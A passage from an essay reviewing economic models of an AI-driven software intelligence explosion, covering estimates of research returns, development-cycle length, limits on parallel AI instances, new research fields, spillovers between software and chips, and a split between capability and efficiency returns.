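| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
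| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1. The chess data separate λ from β best and give a central value below 1, but improving a chess program is a much narrower task than improving AI in general. Most of the estimates also come from years when researchers' computing power was growing, so some of the progress attributed to extra researchers may be due to extra experiments.

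### How long each round takes

The equation treats progress as continuous, as if every small improvement immediately produced more instances. In practice a developer has to find an improvement, test it, build it into a new system and deploy that system. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*, and shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

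The level of AI can rise by more in each round without becoming infinite in finite time. Suppose every round takes a week and squares the level. A level of 2 becomes 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after four weeks. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the level is still finite after any number of weeks. Economists' usual equation leaves out this kind of growth, because in that equation anything faster than exponential becomes infinite in finite time.

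Working on many independent fields mostly increases how much AI improves in each development cycle. If instances work on 200 fields at once, a developer has more improvements to put into the next system, but still has to build and test it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly finds that once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly improvements can lead to further improvements.

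Training is probably the longest part of the cycle. According to Chan and colleagues, a training run can take three months or more, enough time for eight doublings at 11 days each. A developer that had to train a new model from scratch to benefit from any improvement would get only four rounds a year. It could wait less by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by using efficiency gains to shorten training. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes a version in which developers use part of their gains to shorten training runs, which hardly changes its overall forecast. But nobody knows how far developers can shorten the runs.

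### A limit on how many instances can work together

With any λ above zero, the standard equation allows unlimited speed, because enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any amount of time. Trammell rejects this in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026). He adds another input, *parallelization technology*, which is whatever allows people or instances to divide research, coordinate it and recombine the results. Agent teams and accurate simulators are examples. The scarcer input sets the amount of useful research:

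effective research = the smaller of research inputs and the inputs that parallelization technology can use

Suppose a developer starts with 1 million instances and has the technology to make use of up to 100 million. If the number of instances doubles every 11 days, it reaches that limit after 73 days. Additional instances then contribute nothing until the technology improves, and improving it is a research problem with its own limits.

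Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the limit never matters and the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing lasting acceleration.

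A simplified version of the earlier example shows how demanding this is. Suppose the limit applies only to instances, and λ, α and β have their median values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25. Each time the number of available instances doubles, the number that can work together has to rise by 78% to keep growth steady, and growth slows if it rises by less. With an r of 2 instead of 1.2, a rise of 41% would be enough.

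Past data are weak evidence about a limit that researchers have not yet reached. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. If so, historical estimates of r come from a period when the limit didn't matter. An estimate above 1 then doesn't establish that an explosion will happen on fixed inputs, though an estimate below 1 still counts against one. Establishing that it will happen would also require evidence about how fast parallelization technology can improve.

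One reply is that AI is much easier to coordinate than people are. Trammell agrees that switching to AI researchers could greatly raise the limit, but points out that raising the limit doesn't remove it. In the example above, a limit ten times as high would give the developer only another 37 days. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* suggests that AI teams could gain perhaps three- to tenfold from communicating in vectors instead of language and sharing their internal activations, but this too sounds like a one-time improvement.

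Another reply is that developers can stop adding instances and improve the ones they have. Trammell expects AI to develop better research judgement much faster than people can. He also notes that AI models, unlike human researchers, presumably won't leave to start competitors and split the work between rival companies. A limit on how many instances can work together therefore restricts progress from adding instances, which the argument about many fields relies on, but not AI progress in general.

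### Whether new fields keep opening

Having many independent fields should raise Trammell's limit, because each field can use some number of instances. If each field can use 500,000 instances, 20 fields can use 10 million and 200 can use 100 million. But a fixed number of fields raises the limit only once. Going from 20 fields to 200 makes room for just over three more doublings in the number of instances.

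The same is true of the growth equation without a limit. Dividing the same work among ten times as many equal fields makes research 2.5 times as fast if λ is 0.6. This speeds up every round by the same factor but doesn't change r, because doubling the number of instances still multiplies research speed by as much as it did before.

The answer changes if new fields keep opening. Suppose λ is 0.4, so r is 0.8 and progress slows. If the number of fields increases by 26% whenever the number of instances increases tenfold, and the new fields divide the work more finely, r rises to 1.04, just enough for progress to accelerate. If the number of fields doubled with every tenfold increase in instances, r would be about 1.5. Even a slow supply of new fields can therefore matter more in the long run than a large number of fields at the start.

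There is some evidence that AI research has benefited from such a supply. Researchers kept getting larger computers, and some algorithms only work well at a large scale, so each increase made new, easy discoveries possible. This explains the cut from 3 to 1.7 in the adjustments to r. The training efficiency of image recognition doubles every nine months in an estimate that includes this benefit, and every 16 months in OpenAI's estimate, which excludes it by holding capability fixed.

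If the number of computers stays fixed, this source provides no new fields. Research on chips and materials could change that, but it takes longer. As with λ, estimates of r from past data may already include the benefit of new fields.

New fields can also absorb instances without making AI improve any faster, just as new product lines absorb researchers in Young's growth model. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* notes that in such models, technology grows exponentially even with a constant population. But steady growth requires more and more researchers in the semi-endogenous models behind the equation with λ and β.

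For AI, the outcome depends on how gains from different fields combine. Suppose every field improves by 10% a year and new fields open as the number of instances grows. If the gains multiply, ten fields improve AI 2.6-fold a year and 20 fields improve it 6.7-fold, so progress accelerates. If progress is the average across fields, AI improves by 10% a year with ten fields or 20. Gains from better algorithms and cheaper chips come close to multiplying. Gains from better medical data and better legal data combine more like an average, because each mostly helps with its own subject.

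### Fields that help each other

Many fields can together produce explosive growth even if they depend on each other. Davidson and colleagues model linked research sectors in which two feedback loops drive growth. In the technological loop, better software might help engineers design better chips, which then run more AI software researchers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

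Two sectors can accelerate together even when neither could alone. Suppose that whenever software doubles, its growth rate falls by 3.4%, because the extra research effort doesn't quite make up for new ideas getting harder to find. Suppose the same is true of chips, but that doubling either technology also makes the other grow 7.2% faster. When both have doubled, both are growing 3.5% faster than before, so progress accelerates.

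If software research helps chips but chips don't help software, progress in software keeps slowing down. Progress in chips benefits for a while, but eventually slows too. So however many fields contribute to AI, an explosion can happen only if better AI also speeds up work in those fields.

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, a singularity occurs within six years even though people still do 95% of the research outside software. Spillovers between sectors and the extra money for research must therefore account for much of the effect. The simulation is simple and calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, so the date deserves less weight than the finding that a little automation outside software can have a large effect. Research tasks that are hard to automate don't change the result as long as AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

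Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough probabilities that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. It rates acceleration as more likely still when all three work together. The slower loops have higher probabilities, so adding fields such as materials science may make acceleration more likely but also delay it.

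Spillovers conflict with premise 2, that the fields are independent, less than they seem to. The argument about many fields already links the fields, because they all improve the same AI. Suppose instances in ten fields each make AI 7% more efficient in one quarter, without using anything from the other fields. If the gains multiply, AI becomes about twice as efficient, so every field can have about twice as many instances in the next quarter. The fields are independent within each quarter but help each other from one quarter to the next.

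A link between fields does harm only if it lengthens the generation time by making one field wait for another during a round. The argument is therefore strongest when fields need nothing from each other in the short term but gain from each other's results later.

Something similar applies to separate companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that if organisations share their improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is. Companies that keep their discoveries secret lose this benefit, even if their instances work on the right set of fields.

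### More instances and more capable ones

The standard equation measures AI progress by the number of instances that the same computers can run. Ord points out that it therefore describes a "labour explosion", in which AI labour becomes abundant, and leaves out any increase in intelligence. He considers the equation something like a lower bound, since a developer could also use its instances to make AI more intelligent, and would presumably choose the best mix of more instances and more intelligence.

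The equation also implies that enough ordinary researchers can always match an exceptional one. To avoid this implication, Tadepalli separates *capability*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Greater efficiency has the same effect as more instances.

An explosion driven by software requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but people still have to do the rest, which eventually limits overall progress. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover all of them. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and both must be above 1.

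The efficiency return is simpler to calculate. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is 1.07. Each doubling of total research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and anything above 2 is enough for acceleration.

To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's estimate of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting capability return is 3.45, well above the threshold. This figure depends on METR's tasks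 resembling AI research in general, and on long tasks being hard for AI mainly because they are long.

Both estimates are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different inputs:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

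He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The more reliable result is that efficiency had the lower return of the two in 80% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

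The argument about many fields starts from AI that already matches human researchers. Such AI can do nearly all research tasks, so it largely meets the capability condition, and whether progress accelerates depends on efficiency. In this model, efficiency includes more than the number of instances, because doing a task better counts the same as doing it with fewer resources. The model also leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which could lower the returns.

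With an efficiency return of 1.07, progress accelerates only if AI instances divide research nearly as well as people do. If λ was 0.6 for the human researchers behind the estimate and is 0.55 for AI instances, the return falls to 0.98 and progress slows down. If new fields keep opening, or instances coordinate better than people, the return rises above 1 again.
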